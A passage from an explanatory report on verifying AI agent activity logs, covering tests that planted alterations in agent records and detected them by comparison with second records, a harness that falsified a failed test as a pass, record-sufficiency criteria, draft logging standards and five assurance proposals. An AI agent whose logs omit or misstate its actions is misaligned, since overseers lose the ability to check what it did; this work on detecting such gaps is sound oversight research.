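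The later tests are more informative because the researchers knew what they had planted. In the most careful one, they fixed the rules for comparing the accounts before starting 84 runs with a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered records. It reported no inventions in the 84 unaltered records, but reported omissions in 15 of them.

Those omissions actually occurred in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Nobody had tampered with the record, and it looked complete.

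A new record format may cause many false alarms at first. In another test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from the final output of a tool, which the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions, only one false alarm remained. However, the comparison can't detect a change to that final output, because the output never appears in the record of model traffic.

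Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking against a second record. The best of three AI examiners identified 49% of the altered records but also wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues also tested two ways the ledger could be corrupted. In the first, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model received the result, so the ledger recorded a pass. The record of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, because that record contained the code the failed test had returned. In the second, the company running the ledger could rewrite it. The researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every call matched.

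A company that buys access to a model could use the provider's copies in the same way, if the provider keeps them and will release them. The copies show the model's request to send a particular email, but not whether that email left the company, so an auditor would still need the gateway log. The copies are also weaker evidence if the provider built the agent.

The planted inventions cast some doubt on Zhao's assumption that an agent's log never records an action the agent didn't take. An auditor should therefore get a second record before relying on the log to prove that the agent sent an email. Such records are not yet standard. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept one that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

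The tests covered five harnesses and coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. Work that lasts for days and spans several companies' systems may be harder to compare.

### Whether a record explains the decision

An accurate log can still leave a reader unsure what an approval meant. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) says the record of a single disputed or uncertain decision should let a later reader explain the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. From these needs, Brandes derives ten questions for the record to answer, including who decided, under which rule, on what material, for how long, and where someone can object.

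The most useful addition to the record of the email to the press address would be a statement of what the approval does not establish. Approving a document for one journalist doesn't clear it for publication, though a later reader could easily assume it does. The record should also list any condition the approval depends on, such as a client's continued consent.

Brandes separates four properties that people often confuse:

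| Property | Question | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Are the fields present, filled in and consistent? | Software |
| Adequacy | Are the answers specific enough to use? | A reader |
| Fidelity | Is the record true? | Evidence from outside the record |
| Merits | Was the decision right? | A separate review |

A sufficient record must have adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be bad. Brandes constructed a sufficient record of a decision that misapplied a rule, and a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence. Another record falsely presented a split vote as unanimous and passed all four of Brandes' software checks. An auditor could detect this only by comparing the record with the original votes.

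Requiring a field doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had issued to explain why they restricted content. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for one. In one statement, a required field contained only the French word for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Still, the Brandes findings suggest that a company adding a "reason for approval" field should expect some uninformative entries, such as a bare "OK".

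### Logging standards in December 2026

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, rules out relying on a local confirmation. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. It remains a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

The July text from the IETF requires tamper-evident logs that record at least the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related records. It does not require the action's arguments, so a log could meet the minimum even if its entry for an allowed email omits the recipient. Zhao found the same omission in the September version and proposes adding the arguments.

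The draft also leaves each company to choose its policy and its criteria for compliance, which is reasonable for a technical standard. But a company that follows the draft still has to write the equivalent of P-7 before a claim can be audited.

ISO/IEC 24970 is broader, covering logging in AI systems of all kinds. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. ISO listed it at the final approval stage from 28 August, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* already lists a planned German edition.

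The European standard EN 18229-1 is meant to help companies meet the EU AI Act's logging duties. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft covers how to choose which events to log, how logs support monitoring after a product's release, and what the instructions for use should contain. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help, and was still awaiting approval in late September.

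A company might well satisfy such requirements with a single log that its own software writes. Zhao suggests that standards require each company to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. To protect privacy, the second record would hold only the fields that the decision rule needs.

### Five proposals compared on assurance

The five proposals differ in who writes their evidence, and this largely determines which claims an outsider can check.

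| Proposal | Who writes the record | Who can verify it | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 with the AI Controls Matrix | The company writes logs and settings; outside assessors and testers write reports | Assessors; buyers mostly rely on the certificate and reports | The controls existed at the audit, and the agent passed particular tests |
| Five-Plane architecture | The company's policy software and its enforcement planes | Auditors to whom the company gives the records | Which rule and delegated authority applied to a recorded action |
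| Agent Governance Toolkit | The toolkit, on the company's systems | Anyone with the log who trusts its administrators | The toolkit made a particular decision; weak evidence of who approved it |
| Signed-receipt designs | CATP: the company's software. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub: outside authorities and the hub. Sello: the receiving service | Anyone with the public key and the necessary files; in Sello, the owner must decrypt the details | A particular decision, fact or completed action took place |
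| CASE | The company's gateways, release gate and staff | The company and auditors it admits | Releases passed their checks; error rates estimated from samples |

None of the five can by itself support the claim that a person approves every external email. The Five-Plane architecture comes closest on approvals, because its record can link a person's decision to the policy and the delegation chain. The company would still need a complete log from its mail gateway, written by people outside the agent's team, to show that no email bypassed the policy software.

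Sello is more useful for contradicting a claim than for confirming one, because a missing receipt proves little. Suppose a company claims that people approve every order its agent places. A single receipt from an independent supplier can establish that the agent placed an order, and if a complete grant log holds no approval for that order, the claim is false. A customer could therefore benefit from Sello long before most services adopt it.

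An AIUC-1 assessor could check a claim like the one about March only if the company agreed on its scope and obtained the records in advance. CASE's claims about error rates also need a complete record. If reviewers draw their sample from a log that omits some purchases, the error rate they find applies only to the purchases the agent logged.
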